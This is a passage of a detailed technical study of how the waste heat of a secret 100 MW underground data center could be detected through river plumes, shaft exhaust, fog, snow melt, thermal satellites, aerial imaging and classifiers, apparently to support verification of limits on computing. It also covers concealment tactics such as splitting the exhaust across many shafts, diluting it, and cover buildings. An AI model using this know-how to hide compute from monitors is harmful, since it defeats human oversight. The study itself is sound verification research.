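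A lake may behave differently because fresh water is densest at about 4 °C. When a warm discharge mixes with water near freezing, the mixture can be denser than either one and sink. The hole in the ice would then be smaller than expected from the heat alone, and a layer of 4 °C water would build up below. Seawater keeps getting denser as it cools to its freezing point, so a warm plume there floats even in winter, unless extra salt makes it denser.

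Fog is another winter sign. When very cold air passes over warmer water, water vapor condenses just above the surface and looks like steam. If evaporation carries away a third to a half of the 100 MW, the water gives off 13 to 20 kilograms of vapor per second. A bank of fog that returned to the same place every cold morning would stand out on a frozen river, but it might not on an unfrozen one, because the whole river can steam in such weather. Thick fog also blocks an infrared camera's view of the water.

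None of these signs is enough to identify the source. Rapids, springs, sewage outfalls and dams that release deep water all keep stretches of river free of ice in winter. A new hole in the ice is better evidence than an old one, since analysts can compare it with images from earlier winters and check whether the flow or the weather has changed.

### Living things, chemicals and pipes

Fish, corals and algae respond to warm water, and biologists often study them near power stations. The Xiangshan Harbor study found more chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in warmer water. *Thermal discharge-induced seawater warming alters richness, community composition and interactions* found different bacterial communities in coastal water up to 6.5 °C warmer than nearby areas. These effects would be slight for a well-diluted 100 MW discharge, but fishermen might still notice fish gathering at a warm outlet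 in winter. A discharge lasting 100 days would be long enough for algae and bacteria to respond, though perhaps not for corals.

Seawater cooling can also leave a chemical trace. Operators often add chlorine to stop mussels and slime from growing in the pipes. At Angra, the chlorine concentration was 1 milligram per litre at the heat exchangers and 0.04 near the outlet, and most of the bay had no detectable chlorine. Sewage works and ordinary power stations also use chlorine, so finding it in a water sample could confirm an industrial discharge but not what kind.

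The cooling-water structures at a big power station are easy to find. Faulkner and colleagues took the position and size of Heysham's outfall channels from Google Maps, and the plant that Zhu and colleagues studied discharges through an open channel 6.2 km long. A 100 MW site needs only one buried pipe about 1.2 m across, with an outlet on the riverbed or seabed. The intake would need pumps and screens to keep out fish and debris, and the screens need regular cleaning. From above, the finished installation could resemble a town's waterworks, so it would be easiest to notice while crews were digging the trench and laying the pipe into the water.

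## What would the air leaving a ventilation shaft reveal?

An underground site with no river or good aquifer nearby can still release its heat into the air, as ordinary data centers do. The atmosphere can easily absorb it. A wind of 5 metres per second carries 25,000 cubic metres of air every second through an area 100 m wide and 50 m high, and 100 MW would warm that air by only about 3 K. But the heat first has to come up through shafts that open at the surface.

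### How much air and water it takes

Air carries heat in two forms. Sensible heat raises the air's temperature. Latent heat is the energy water absorbs when it evaporates, and the air carries it away as water vapor without getting warmer.

If the air stays dry and warms by 15 K, the reference case needs

10^8 W ÷ (1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg·K × 15 K) ≈ 5,500 m³ per second

If evaporation does all the work, it needs

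10^8 W ÷ (2.43 × 10^6 J/kg) ≈ 41 kg of water per second

or about 3,500 tonnes a day. One good well could supply that much, but a reservoir the size of Cheyenne Mountain's would last only five days.

Evaporation reduces the airflow a site needs only if the air also gets warmer. A cubic metre of air can hold about 13 grams of water vapor at 15 °C and 30 grams at 30 °C. If air enters at 15 °C with a relative humidity of 60% and leaves saturated at the same temperature, it picks up so little moisture that the site would need about 8,000 cubic metres per second, more than a dry system needs. If it leaves saturated at 30 °C, about 1,300 cubic metres per second is enough. About three quarters of the heat is then carried as latent heat in the water vapor, and the site evaporates about 30 kg of water per second. A wet system therefore needs less than a quarter of the airflow of a dry one, but the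 moisture in its exhaust can condense into a cloud.

### What deep gold mines manage

The nearest working comparison is a very deep mine, where the operator has to bring tens of megawatts of heat from hot rock and machinery to the surface. *Modern cooling strategies for ultra-deep hydropower mines* (Du Plessis, Scott and Moorcroft, 2006) gives a heat load of 52.8 MW, about half the reference case, for the No. 4 shaft at Kloof, a South African gold mine 3,287 m deep. Of that heat, 10.2 MW comes from the air, which warms as its own weight compresses it on the way down.

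Kloof's main exhaust shaft is 7.3 m across and can carry 668 cubic metres of air per second, moving at 16 metres per second. When the paper appeared, two fans were moving 460 cubic metres per second, and a third was due to raise the flow to about 600 kg per second. Each fan uses about 2.5 MW of electricity at its rated output.

The mine also has refrigeration plants underground, which release their heat into the return air, the used air leaving the mine. Du Plessis and colleagues allow 45 kilojoules of heat per kilogram of this air, which limits the plants to releasing 27.5 MW. They can provide at most 22 MW of cooling, because the electricity that runs them also becomes heat. Plants on the surface supply most of the planned system's useful cooling, 32.6 MW out of 52.6 MW.

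Other mines have run into the same limit. Underground central refrigeration plants always discharge their heat into the return air, and this often decides where engineers put them, according to *Air-Cooling and Refrigeration Equipment*. The difficulty of managing that heat led mines to move central cooling plants to the surface, according to Engineering News' *South Africa remains a leader in the evolution of cooling*. Mponeng, a gold mine in the same district, already had more than 100 MW of refrigeration capacity by 2015, according to *Hard ice technology delivers cost savings*, a case study by Howden, which built the mine's ice plant. Howden says that capacity to install more heat-rejection machinery underground is limited below 1,500 to 2,000 m. Its solution was to make ice on the surface and drop it down the shaft. The plant can now provide up to 24 MW of refrigeration, and four banks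 of evaporative condensers with 12 coils each get rid of its heat, according to Crown Publications' *Mine cooling ice systems and the Mponeng ice plant expansion*.

Mining companies can therefore cool very large heat loads underground, but they do it with outdoor equipment that the builders of a secret site would want to avoid. A data center would have some advantages over a mine. It could be much shallower, in cool rock, and take in fresh air at 15 °C, whereas a mine's air is already warm and humid when it reaches the refrigeration plant. Chips also tolerate warmer conditions than miners do, so the site might not need refrigeration.

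The table compares the airflow for 100 MW with the capacity of Kloof's exhaust shaft. The fan power is an estimate for fans that are 70% efficient and work against 1,000 pascals, a plausible pressure for a shallow site.

| How the air carries 100 MW | Airflow | Exhaust shafts of Kloof's size | Fan power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves saturated at 30 °C | 1,300 m³/s | 2 | 2 MW |
| Absorbs 45 kJ/kg, as at Kloof | 1,900 m³/s | 3 | 3 MW |
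| Stays dry, warms by 15 K | 5,500 m³/s | 8 or 9 | 8 MW |
| Stays dry, warms by 3 K | 28,000 m³/s | 41 | 39 MW |

The site would also need a similar area of intakes. Even the wet option would move more air than the whole Mindola copper mine in Zambia, where five main fan installations circulate just over 1,000 cubic metres per second, according to *Ventilation and refrigeration practices together with environmental thermal problems*. The dry option with a 15 K rise would need about 67 MW for the fans alone if they ran at Kloof's fan pressure, which is much higher because the air there is pushed through kilometres of shafts and workings.

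### Why the air itself looks faint

Clear warm air leaving a shaft hardly shows in an infrared image. Infrared cameras that view the ground work mostly at wavelengths of 8 to 12 micrometres, because air absorbs little of the ground's radiation there. A material that absorbs little at some wavelength also emits little at that wavelength, so the warm air, which is nearly as transparent as the air around it, emits little that these cameras can detect.

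Ten metres of clear, saturated air at 30 °C absorbs very roughly 1% of the infrared in this band. If the air is 15 K warmer than the ground behind it, it changes the ground's apparent temperature by only one or two tenths of a kelvin. For dry exhaust, the change is closer to a hundredth of a kelvin. A camera pointed straight down at a rising column looks through more of the warm air, but the column cools as it mixes with its surroundings. Water vapor emits much more strongly at other wavelengths, such as those around 6 micrometres, but a satellite can't use them because vapor in the rest of the atmosphere blocks them.

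Solid surfaces are much easier to detect, because concrete, soil and painted steel emit infrared almost perfectly. A louvre (a slatted vent cover) or shaft collar (the rim at the top) that the exhaust has warmed by 15 K appears nearly 15 K warmer in infrared. The warm area is small, though. At Kloof's air speed, the openings for the dry option would total about 350 square metres and radiate about 30 kilowatts more than their surroundings, or 0.03% of the heat leaving the site. The ground would also warm, but only within a few metres of each shaft.

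Aerial images can reveal openings that have no machinery behind them. ITRC, a coalition of American environmental regulators, lists a case in which high-resolution and thermal aerial images identified openings at an abandoned mine in Colorado. The time of day matters because the ground's temperature varies much more than the exhaust's. A vent at 30 °C would stand out against frozen soil on a clear winter night, but on a summer afternoon, when sunlit rock can reach 40 °C, it would look cool or blend in with the rock. Researchers at the Nevada National Security Site have worked on predicting when the ground above a tunnel contrasts most with its surroundings, so that aircraft can take thermal images then.

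### Clouds, snow and frost

Humid exhaust is easiest to see in cold weather. Suppose saturated air at 30 °C mixes with an equal amount of air at 0 °C. The mixture is about 15 °C and contains about 17 grams of water per cubic metre, but air at that temperature can hold only 13. As some of the excess condenses, it releases heat, which lets the air hold a little more vapor, so only about 2 grams per cubic metre end up as droplets. This is still several times as much water as in ordinary fog.

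Unlike vapor, the droplets scatter visible light and absorb infrared strongly. A few metres of cloud this dense will block a thermal camera's view, so the cloud looks like a warm solid surface and hides the vent.

The cloud disappears when enough outside air has mixed in. At 0 °C and 80% humidity, it takes about 20 parts of outside air to one part of exhaust, which a moderate wind could mix in within a few hundred metres. At -20 °C, it takes more than 100 parts, so the cloud trails much farther. In warm, dry weather the mixture may never become saturated, so the only cloud may be a thin mist at the opening. That mist forms inside the shaft, because rising air expands and cools. In a shaft 100 m deep, about 30 tonnes of water a day would condense with the wet option. Some would run down the walls, and some would leave as droplets.

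Exhaust that stays dry does not form a cloud. It contains no more moisture than the outside air, so mixing the two cannot produce condensation. Keeping the exhaust dry requires more than four times the airflow.

Melted snow can reveal heat that a thermal camera might miss. Melting a 30 cm layer of settled snow takes about 20 megajoules per square metre. If only 1% of the site's heat reached the snow, it could melt about 0.4 hectares a day. Most of the exhaust from a vertical shaft would rise clear of the ground, so the bare patch might be little more than a ring around the collar. A vent that blows sideways from a hillside would clear a larger area. Fresh snow would cover the patch again, but if snow kept melting first in the same place after every snowfall, ordinary photographs would show the pattern.

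Cloud droplets from moist exhaust can also freeze as white rime on trees or fences that are below freezing. If 1% of the moisture from the wet option settled over one hectare, it would leave about 2.6 kg of ice per square metre every day. Dry, warm exhaust would keep nearby branches free of frost. Subways, mines and heating plants can leave similar patterns, but one on an otherwise empty hillside would give an analyst a place to investigate.

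Water vapor that has not condensed is a weaker clue. Adding 41 kg of vapor per second to the 25,000 cubic metres of wind that pass each second in the opening example would raise the humidity by about 1.6 grams per cubic metre. Humidity meters upwind and downwind could measure that difference, but someone reading a single meter could easily mistake it for a change in the weather.

### Shimmer, vibration and noise

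Warm air leaving a ventilation shaft can make the scenery behind it shimmer, as happens above a hot road. Warm air bends light slightly less than cool air, so a turbulent stream of it distorts the view. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), a report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, estimates the size of this effect for an observer on the ground 3 km from a vent, looking through a lens 6 cm wide at scenery 7 km beyond the vent. The shimmer would move points in the background by an estimated 110 times the smallest shift that the lens can resolve.

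That ratio is too high. The values listed in the paper give 70, and its figure for how strongly air bends light is more than three times the real one. With the correct figure, and exhaust 15 K warmer than its surroundings instead of 30 K, the ratio is about 10. The paper's conclusion still holds, because a ratio of 10 is easy to detect with simple equipment.

However, the method needs a distant background. From above, the ground is only a few metres behind the exhaust, so the shimmer shifts the ground's apparent position by less than a millimetre. Happer and colleagues therefore consider detection from overhead very difficult. A government that could put an observer on a nearby hill might notice a vent that its satellites had missed.

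Fans also shake the structures around them. A laser vibrometer can measure this vibration from a distance by bouncing a beam off a surface and detecting tiny changes in the frequency of the reflected light. The JASON report lists ventilation openings among the most straightforward targets. Litton Systems, a defense company, had already used a laser to measure the vibration of an exhaust stack above underground generators, and it suggested that drones or satellites could do the same for some targets. The report cautions that a well-hidden facility may have no exposed stack to aim at. This is a serious problem if the target is a small bunker, but much less so if it is a site that has to push thousands of cubic metres of air per second through openings in the ground.

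The fans would be audible, too. Without silencers, fans for the dry option might produce very roughly 60 decibels at 1 km, about the level of a conversation. Silencers could reduce that greatly, but would require larger ducts or more fan power. Happer and colleagues call detecting an exhaust fan "of little value in itself", but think that pinpointing one could help locate ducts and entrances.

Radar is another way to find the openings. A radar pulse that enters a tunnel comes back late, which smears the tunnel's image. The JASON report proposes processing the signal to turn the smear into a bright spot and estimate the tunnel's depth. At the time, this had worked only in a computer simulation, and the next step was to try it on real radar data.

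The report also describes how hundreds of people searched for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarized zone between 1974 and 1990 and found only four, mainly thanks to defectors, the builders' mistakes and luck. Defectors said that about a dozen had been complete by the 1970s. But infiltration tunnels produce almost no heat, so the search is better evidence of how hard it is to find a tunnel that emits little than of how hard it is to find a site that releases 100 MW through its vents.

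### Spreading, diluting or covering the exhaust

Dividing the exhaust among many shafts reduces the heat each one releases but doesn't cool the air. With 100 shafts, each would release 1 MW, about as much as the data centers that Koopmanschap and Barten think can be mistaken for a hospital or supermarket. In the dry option, each shaft would carry 55 cubic metres of air per second through an opening about 2.6 m across. If the openings were 200 m apart, connecting them would take about 20 km of tunnel. A city might already have that many vents, but in empty country a hundred new ones would themselves be a sign of the facility.

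Diluting the exhaust with more air would cool it, but reducing the temperature rise from 15 K to 3 K would take five times as much air. Pushing that through the same shafts would take about 25 times the pressure and 125 times the fan power, so the operator would have to dig more shafts instead. Even with enough shafts, the fans in the example above would need 39 MW, and their electricity would add to the heat. Wind dilutes the exhaust outside anyway, so the main benefit would be cooler louvres and, for humid exhaust, less cloud.

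An ordinary building could cover the openings, but it would still have to release 100 MW of heat, which is a lot for one building. The dry option would replace all the air in a 10-hectare factory with a 10 m ceiling every three minutes. If the heat escaped through the factory's bare metal roof instead, the roof would be about 50 K warmer than the outside air. Using the heat to warm buildings would help only in winter, and at 50 watts per square metre, absorbing it all would take 2 square kilometres of floor space.

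Large roof vents would look normal on a foundry or a glassworks, so a data center beneath one could be much harder to identify from its exhaust. An inspector could test the cover explanation from above ground by measuring the speed, temperature and humidity of the air at the intakes and vents. These measurements would give the heat output in megawatts, which the inspector could compare with the fuel and electricity that the factory's declared business requires.

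## What can thermal sensors see from above?

To detect a buried data center, a satellite has to distinguish a small warm surface, such as the rim of a shaft or a strip of river, from a landscape whose temperature varies by tens of kelvin. The small size of the source, the weather and other warm surfaces on the ground usually cause more difficulty than sensor sensitivity, because the best sensors can measure differences of less than 0.1 K.

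### How a sensor turns radiation into temperature

Every surface emits infrared radiation, and it emits more as it gets warmer. A thermal sensor divides the ground into pixels and measures the radiation from each one. Software then works out the temperature that would produce it. The radiation that reaches the sensor is approximately

L = τ × [ε × B(T) + (1 − ε) × L_sky] + L_air

where B(T) is the radiation from a perfect emitter at temperature T. The emissivity, ε, is the fraction of that ideal amount that the surface actually emits. The surface also reflects some of the infrared from the sky, L_sky. The atmosphere lets a fraction τ through and adds some radiation of its own, L_air. An analyst who wants T has to estimate all the rest.

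Emissivity causes little trouble over water, soil, plants and painted surfaces, which all emit more than 90% as much thermal radiation as an ideal emitter. A 1% error in emissivity changes the calculated temperature by roughly half a kelvin. Bare metal can cause much larger errors. A shiny roof at 30 °C with an emissivity of 0.2 mostly reflects the cold sky, and on a clear, dry day it could look colder than -20 °C.

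Water vapor in the air can make the ground look several kelvin too cool. Analysts correct for this by comparing readings at two wavelengths that vapor absorbs unequally. The remaining error is nearly the same over a few kilometers, so the temperature difference between two neighboring pixels is much more reliable than the temperature of either.

A thermal sensor has two separate specifications for temperature. The noise-equivalent temperature difference is the smallest temperature difference the sensor can distinguish from its own noise, and the absolute accuracy is how close the reported temperature is to the true one. *Trusted Thermal Measurement. Proven in Orbit*, from the German company constellr, lists a noise-equivalent temperature difference of 0.05 to 0.15 K for its SkyBee satellites, but an absolute accuracy of 1.0 to 1.5 K. The noise-equivalent temperature difference matters for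 spotting a vent in a field, while absolute accuracy matters for deciding whether a whole lake is too warm, unless a similar lake nearby can serve as a comparison.

Most thermal satellites measure longwave infrared, at about 8 to 12 micrometres. SatVu, a British company, built its first satellite for midwave infrared, at about 3 to 5 micrometres. For a surface near 15 °C, each extra kelvin adds about 1.7% to the radiation at 10 micrometres and 4.3% at 4 micrometres, so midwave sensors respond more strongly to small hot spots. But the radiation at 4 micrometres is nearly 20 times fainter than at 10. Reflected sunlight can also make a surface look several kelvin too warm in midwave images, so they are easier to interpret at night.

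At either wavelength, the sensor detects only the surface. A river's longwave radiation comes from the top few hundredths of a millimetre of water, so a warm layer a metre down doesn't affect the image unless its heat reaches the surface.

### How pixels dilute the heat

A pixel reports roughly the average temperature of everything inside it. If a source fills a fraction f of the pixel and is ΔT warmer than the rest, the pixel warms by about

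ΔT_pixel = f × ΔT

A vent 10 m square whose solid surfaces are 20 K warmer than the ground around it fills 1% of a pixel 100 m across and raises the pixel's average temperature by 0.2 K. If the pixels are 3.5 m across, the vent covers the area of about eight. Usually four pixels lie wholly within it and show the full 20 K.

In Lau's typical river, a 100 MW discharge leaves a warm strip very roughly 10 m wide and 1.5 K warmer than the surrounding water about 100 m downstream of the outlet. Because the strip is long, its effect on a pixel is calculated differently. The table assumes that the strip crosses the whole pixel and that the rest of the pixel is ordinary river water.

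| Pixel size | Vent, 10 m square, 20 K warmer | Strip of river, 10 m wide, 1.5 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.2 K | 0.15 K |
| 70 m | 0.4 K | 0.2 K |
| 30 m | 2.2 K | 0.5 K |
| 3.5 m | 20 K in about four pixels | 1.5 K, about two pixels across |

The 100 m figure for the river is optimistic. The river is 91 m wide, so every pixel of that size includes some bank. If the bank is 10 K warmer than the water, misaligning two images by 2 m changes the average by 0.2 K, which is as large as the signal. Mixing makes no difference at this scale, because a pixel as wide as the river averages the same heat whether the warm water stays near one bank or spreads across.

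Thermal sensors can detect large, weak sources without small pixels. A closed lake of 1 square kilometre that is 3 K too warm covers about 100 pixels of 100 m, and even an old satellite could easily measure the excess. By contrast, an exhaust shaft the size of Kloof's, with a collar 15 K warmer than the ground, would raise the measured temperature of a 30 m pixel by at most 0.7 K and that of a 100 m pixel by 0.06 K.

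### Which satellites are working

The public systems range from civil satellites that cover the whole Earth to commercial ones that photograph single sites.

| System | Thermal pixel | How often it can look | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-3 (Europe) | 1 km | About daily | Newest satellite sent its first thermal images in late 2026 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (US) | 100 m | Every 8 days between them | Both working in 2025 |
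| ECOSTRESS (NASA, on the space station) | About 70 m | Every few days, at varying hours | Working in 2025 |
| SkyBee-1 and 2 (constellr) | 30 m | Every 1.5 days | Supplying data in May 2026 |
| HotSat-2 (SatVu) | 3.5 m at best | On request | In commercial operation since June 2026 |
| Osiris (Hydrosat) | 25 m | Daily | First two launches due in 2027 |

Sentinel-3's status comes from the European Space Agency's (ESA) *First thermal images from Sentinel-3C radiometer*, and ESA also gives the SkyBee pixel size and revisit time. Its *Discover detailed thermal data from constellr* (2026) describes both SkyBee satellites as supplying data to researchers. Landsat 8 and ECOSTRESS have far outlived their planned missions, so neither is certain to keep operating. Both have low noise, about 0.05 K for Landsat and 0.1 K for ECOSTRESS, but their large pixels make them poor at finding vents.

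SatVu's record shows that this capability has been fragile. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, worked only from June to December 2023, and *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer*, from the trade publication Payload, reports a gap of more than two years between its failure and the first images from HotSat-2. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) says the company started selling HotSat-2 images in June 2026. HotSat-3 had returned its first images by December 7, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). SatVu plans eight satellites in all so it can image the same place more often.

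The National (2026) reported SatVu's claim that its cameras are "30 times more powerful" than those of Landsat and Europe's Copernicus program. For Landsat, that roughly matches the difference in pixel width, which is 100 m for Landsat and 3.5 m for SatVu. The claim doesn't compare temperature sensitivity, and SatVu's announcements of its images don't include a figure for it.

Thermal sensors with small pixels cover less ground. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) gives a scene size of 16 square kilometres, so covering a country the size of China once would take about 600,000 scenes. SatVu's rival Hydrosat (2026) collects images of more than 10 million square kilometres a day, slightly more than China's area, with its two existing satellites, VanZyl-1 and VanZyl-2. Its planned Osiris satellites would image strips 160 to 340 km wide, day and night, with 25 m pixels.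 The 10 m vent would raise the temperature measured in one of those pixels by about 3 K. If Osiris performs as advertised, a government could for the first time buy thermal images that both cover a whole country and have a reasonable chance of showing a vent that size.

Adding thermal satellites doesn't always improve the chance of finding warm water or warm vents. Greece's four new wildfire satellites, described in ESA's *Hellenic Fire System achieves first light* (2026), are designed to detect active fires, which are hundreds of kelvin hotter than anything a data center releases.

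### Cloud, sun and other warm things

Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared completely, so SatVu's claim to monitor "regardless of weather" can't be true of an infrared camera. Thermal infrared can pass through some smoke, because smoke particles are much smaller than cloud droplets.

About two thirds of the Earth is cloudy at any moment. If a third of passes are clear, the two Landsats would get about four usable looks at a site during a 100-day run, and the SkyBee pair about 22. The chance that all 12 Landsat passes would be cloudy is less than 1% if each is independent, but cloudy weather tends to last. In a monsoon or a northern winter, a site might stay covered for most of the run. constellr also sells a daily product that fills such gaps. *Expanding access to thermal intelligence with UP42* describes it as "cloud-free, modelled", combining the company's measurements with other sources.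 A modelled temperature for a cloudy day is not evidence about whether a vent was warm.

The time of day matters nearly as much as cloud cover. Sunlit rock, asphalt and roofs become 20 K or more warmer than shaded ground, so a midday thermal image of an industrial district shows many warm patches with no internal heat source. Most of these patches have faded by the last hours before dawn. Land also reaches the same temperature as the water beside it twice a day, as it warms in the morning and cools in the evening, and a river can then almost vanish from a thermal image.

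Few satellites pass just before dawn, the best time to find a vent. Landsat takes most of its images in mid-morning. According to the World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite*, HotSat-2's orbit crosses the equator at noon, so it passes over most places near midday and midnight. The midnight pass is far better for finding a vent. ECOSTRESS passes at a different hour each time, so its images are harder to compare, but some are taken just before dawn.

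### What repeated images add

A single image shows that something is warm, but a series can also show when it became warm and reveal a temperature rise too small to stand out in any one image.

Suppose a pixel's temperature, measured against its neighbours, varies by σ from one clear image to the next for ordinary reasons such as soil moisture and wind. With N clear images from before the computers start and another N while they run, an analyst can detect a rise of s, at three times the expected error, if

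N = 18 × (σ/s)²

If σ is 1 K, detecting the 10 m vent's 2.2 K rise in a 30 m pixel takes about four clear images before and four after. SkyBee could collect all eight in about five weeks. In a 100 m pixel the rise is only 0.2 K, so detecting it takes 450 images before and 450 after, which the Landsats would need about 60 years to collect. Detecting the warming in the strip of river takes 72 images with a single 30 m pixel, but averaging several pixels along the bank could reduce that considerably.

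A threshold of three times the expected error is reasonable for checking one suspected site, but it produces too many false alarms when searching a whole country. At 30 m resolution, a thermal image of China has almost 11 billion pixels. About one in 740 would exceed the threshold by chance, giving about 14 million false alarms. A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but it would still flag bakeries, greenhouses, sewage works and heating plants, which really are warm. Thermal images are therefore much more useful to a government that already has a list of suspected sites.

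Repeated images also help identify the source of the heat. A boiler house warms up in winter, and a factory may cool down at weekends. A vent that starts giving off heat on a definite date and is equally warm at midnight in July and January is more consistent with a data center, though it could also belong to a mine or a chemical plant. The images should be real measurements from the same sensor at the same hour, because sunlight alone can cause larger changes than those the analyst is looking for.

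### Thermal images of a real data center

The best-known thermal satellite image of a data center shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released the image in December 2025 and reported distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. It said the image clearly showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

SatVu didn't name the operator, but Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which uses 700 MW. The article also says the image probably dates from 2023, before HotSat-1 failed, although SatVu had described the image as showing "near-real-time activity".

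A 3.5 m sensor can plausibly tell running chillers from idle ones, but SatVu sells these images and published no electricity records or ground measurements to check its interpretation against. The image is also weak evidence about concealment. If it does show the Riot mine, that site releases seven times the heat of the reference case, through equipment in plain view, at a location that was already known.

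SatVu makes stronger claims for HotSat-2. According to its *First light, real insight* (2026), the satellite found a Cuban refinery running on April 25, 2026, two days before the government announced the refinery's first products, and showed a gas plant in Australia at 50% of capacity at night. SatVu published both images on May 7, after the Cuban announcement, so nobody could test the refinery image as a prediction. Refineries and gas plants also have furnaces and flares at hundreds of degrees, while a data center's cooling water rarely exceeds 50 °C.

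SatVu suggests that investors could use repeated images to learn when a new data center starts operating. Epoch AI already does something similar at closer range, sometimes using thermal images from drones to find out when a site is running. In both cases, the analyst already knows which building to look at.

### What ordinary photographs have shown

The most detailed public case studies of data centers from above used ordinary daylight images, not thermal ones. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a trained imagery analyst studied two sites this way.

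The first, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, has a planned capacity of 100 MW, the same as the reference case. Its developer, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image with 10 m pixels from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished. The steel appeared to be nearing completion only around August. The images were therefore good enough to contradict the company's account, unless Khazna meant something else by "steel structures".

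The second site is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The analyst identified gas turbines, backup generators, three substations, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Estimates of the site's power based on its cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which is consistent with the expected 300 MW but too broad to check a limit precisely. Commissioned aerial photographs showed 35 turbines at the site, which had been offered permits for 15. By October 2025, a satellite image showed 12.

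The analyst concluded that such images work better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, and are not well suited to finding an unknown one. Smaller data centers can sit inside existing buildings, and even very large ones may look too generic to recognize. Recent high-resolution images also cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. The analyst left thermal imaging to future research, but reasonably expected that HotSat-2 would probably show useful detail.

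Most of what the analyst identified at Memphis would be absent from a buried site, or at least separated from the computers. The Ajman pictures may be more relevant, because digging a large underground complex also disturbs the ground for months.

### Why an image classifier doesn't test buried sites

The 10 MW detection threshold is based on Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the four it missed had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

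Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample, so the real threshold could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, a search of a million large buildings would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

A classifier learns to recognize known data centers, mostly by their shape and outdoor cooling equipment. An underground data center may show neither. Finding every large site in a sample of known data centers shows that those above 10 MW usually have these features, but not that the classifier would find a site built to look different.

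### Aircraft and military sensors

An aircraft can get far closer than a satellite. A good thermal camera flown at 2 km can have pixels about 40 cm across on the ground and noise of 0.02 or 0.03 K, so the 10 m vent would fill some 600 pixels. The crew can also fly beneath high cloud, fly in the hour before dawn, and view a hillside from the side to look for a horizontal vent that might be hidden from above.

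Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can refuse overflight, which weakens aerial surveillance against the kind of actor most likely to run a large hidden facility. A treaty that guaranteed overflight would remove this obstacle and would probably improve thermal detection more than any likely advance in commercial satellites.

Much less is public about military satellites. The United States openly operates infrared satellites that warn of missile launches, but these are designed to detect rocket exhaust at more than a thousand degrees. It keeps secret whether its reconnaissance satellites also take thermal images, how sensitive they are, and how often they observe a given place.

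Physics limits the detail that military thermal sensors can capture. In 2012, the US National Reconnaissance Office gave NASA two unused telescopes with mirrors 2.4 m across. From a height of 300 km, such a mirror can't distinguish objects less than about 1.5 m apart at a wavelength of 10 micrometres, or 0.6 m at 4 micrometres. A military sensor could therefore be several times sharper than HotSat-2, but probably not a hundred times. Other governments are seeking comparable sensors. *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (Faleti, 2026) reports that Hydrosat's Nyktòs program will develop high-resolution thermal imaging for their intelligence and reconnaissance missions.

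A sharper image would make vents, outlets and warm pipes easier to find. It would help much less where the heat spreads out before reaching the surface, or never reaches it.

### Heat that leaves nothing to image

Waste heat is most clearly hidden from thermal sensors in deep rock and in deep or well-sealed aquifers. The heat takes many years to reach the surface and then warms it by less than 0.1 K, so during the run only pumps, wellheads and any heated buildings would be warmer than their surroundings. Heated water trapped below the surface of a layered lake is also invisible until the layers mix.

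In a large river, the heat is at the surface but too diluted to detect in practice. Fully mixed into 1,000 cubic metres per second, 100 MW raises the water temperature by 0.024 K, about half of Landsat's noise in a single pixel. Averaging thousands of pixels would reduce the noise, but not the temperature variation caused by weather. If the natural difference between the water upstream and downstream varied by 0.5 K from one image to the next, detecting the rise would take about 7,800 clear images before the run and as many during it. A satellite would have a realistic chance of detecting the heat only near the outlet, before the plume mixed into the river.

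## How do existing underground data centers get rid of their heat?

Companies have run data centers in old mines and bunkers for more than a decade, because rock protects the computers and an existing cavern can be cheap to fit out. The largest is nearly the size of the reference case. Operators that have disclosed how they cool these sites send the heat into a fjord, a lake inside the mine, the outside air or a city's heating network, and no site is known to rely on dry rock to absorb it.

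Operators usually publish a site's capacity, the load it could support, rather than the electricity it draws. Most of the figures below are therefore upper limits on the heat each site produces.

### Two Norwegian mountains cooled by fjords

The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in western Norway occupies a former olivine mine, 700 m inside a mountain and 60 m below sea level. DCD's *Data mining* (2025), an article in a trade publication, reports 80 MW of capacity in use. This is probably the capacity customers have reserved, not the measured power draw, because it equals the entire capacity of the first construction phase. An older article, Computer Weekly's *Sustainability credentials of underground datacentre in Norway lure green investment fund*, reported 10 MW in operation and 200 MW planned.

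A loop of fresh water carries heat from the computer halls to heat exchangers, which pass it to seawater from the fjord. The seawater arrives at 8 °C, according to Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month*. There are 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, a total of 90 MW, according to DCD. If the seawater warms by 10 K, removing 80 MW takes about 1.9 cubic metres of seawater per second.

Capacity says all the warm water goes to a nearby salmon farm, but DCD describes a plan that still needed government approval and would reuse only 20 to 25% of the heat. Most of the heat would still enter the fjord.

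Mats Andersson, Lefdal's chief commercial officer, told DCD that no local resident had ever complained about the site, which is hidden inside the mountain. But the fjord is 500 m deep, and neither article gives a discharge temperature or any measured warming. Lefdal is good evidence that a fjord can cool a site of this size, but it doesn't show that the warm water would be hard to find.

Green Mountain's data center on the island of Rennesøy, near Stavanger, is much smaller, but more information about its heat is public. It occupies six halls where NATO once stored ammunition. Green Mountain's *Ny ringvirkningsrapport* (2024), a press release, gives its capacity as about 16.5 MW. According to Green Mountain's *Cooling*, fjord water at 8 °C flows by gravity from a depth of 100 m into a basin, passes through a titanium heat exchanger and returns to the fjord. The company says it needs only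 3 kilowatts of electricity to remove 1,000 kilowatts of heat.

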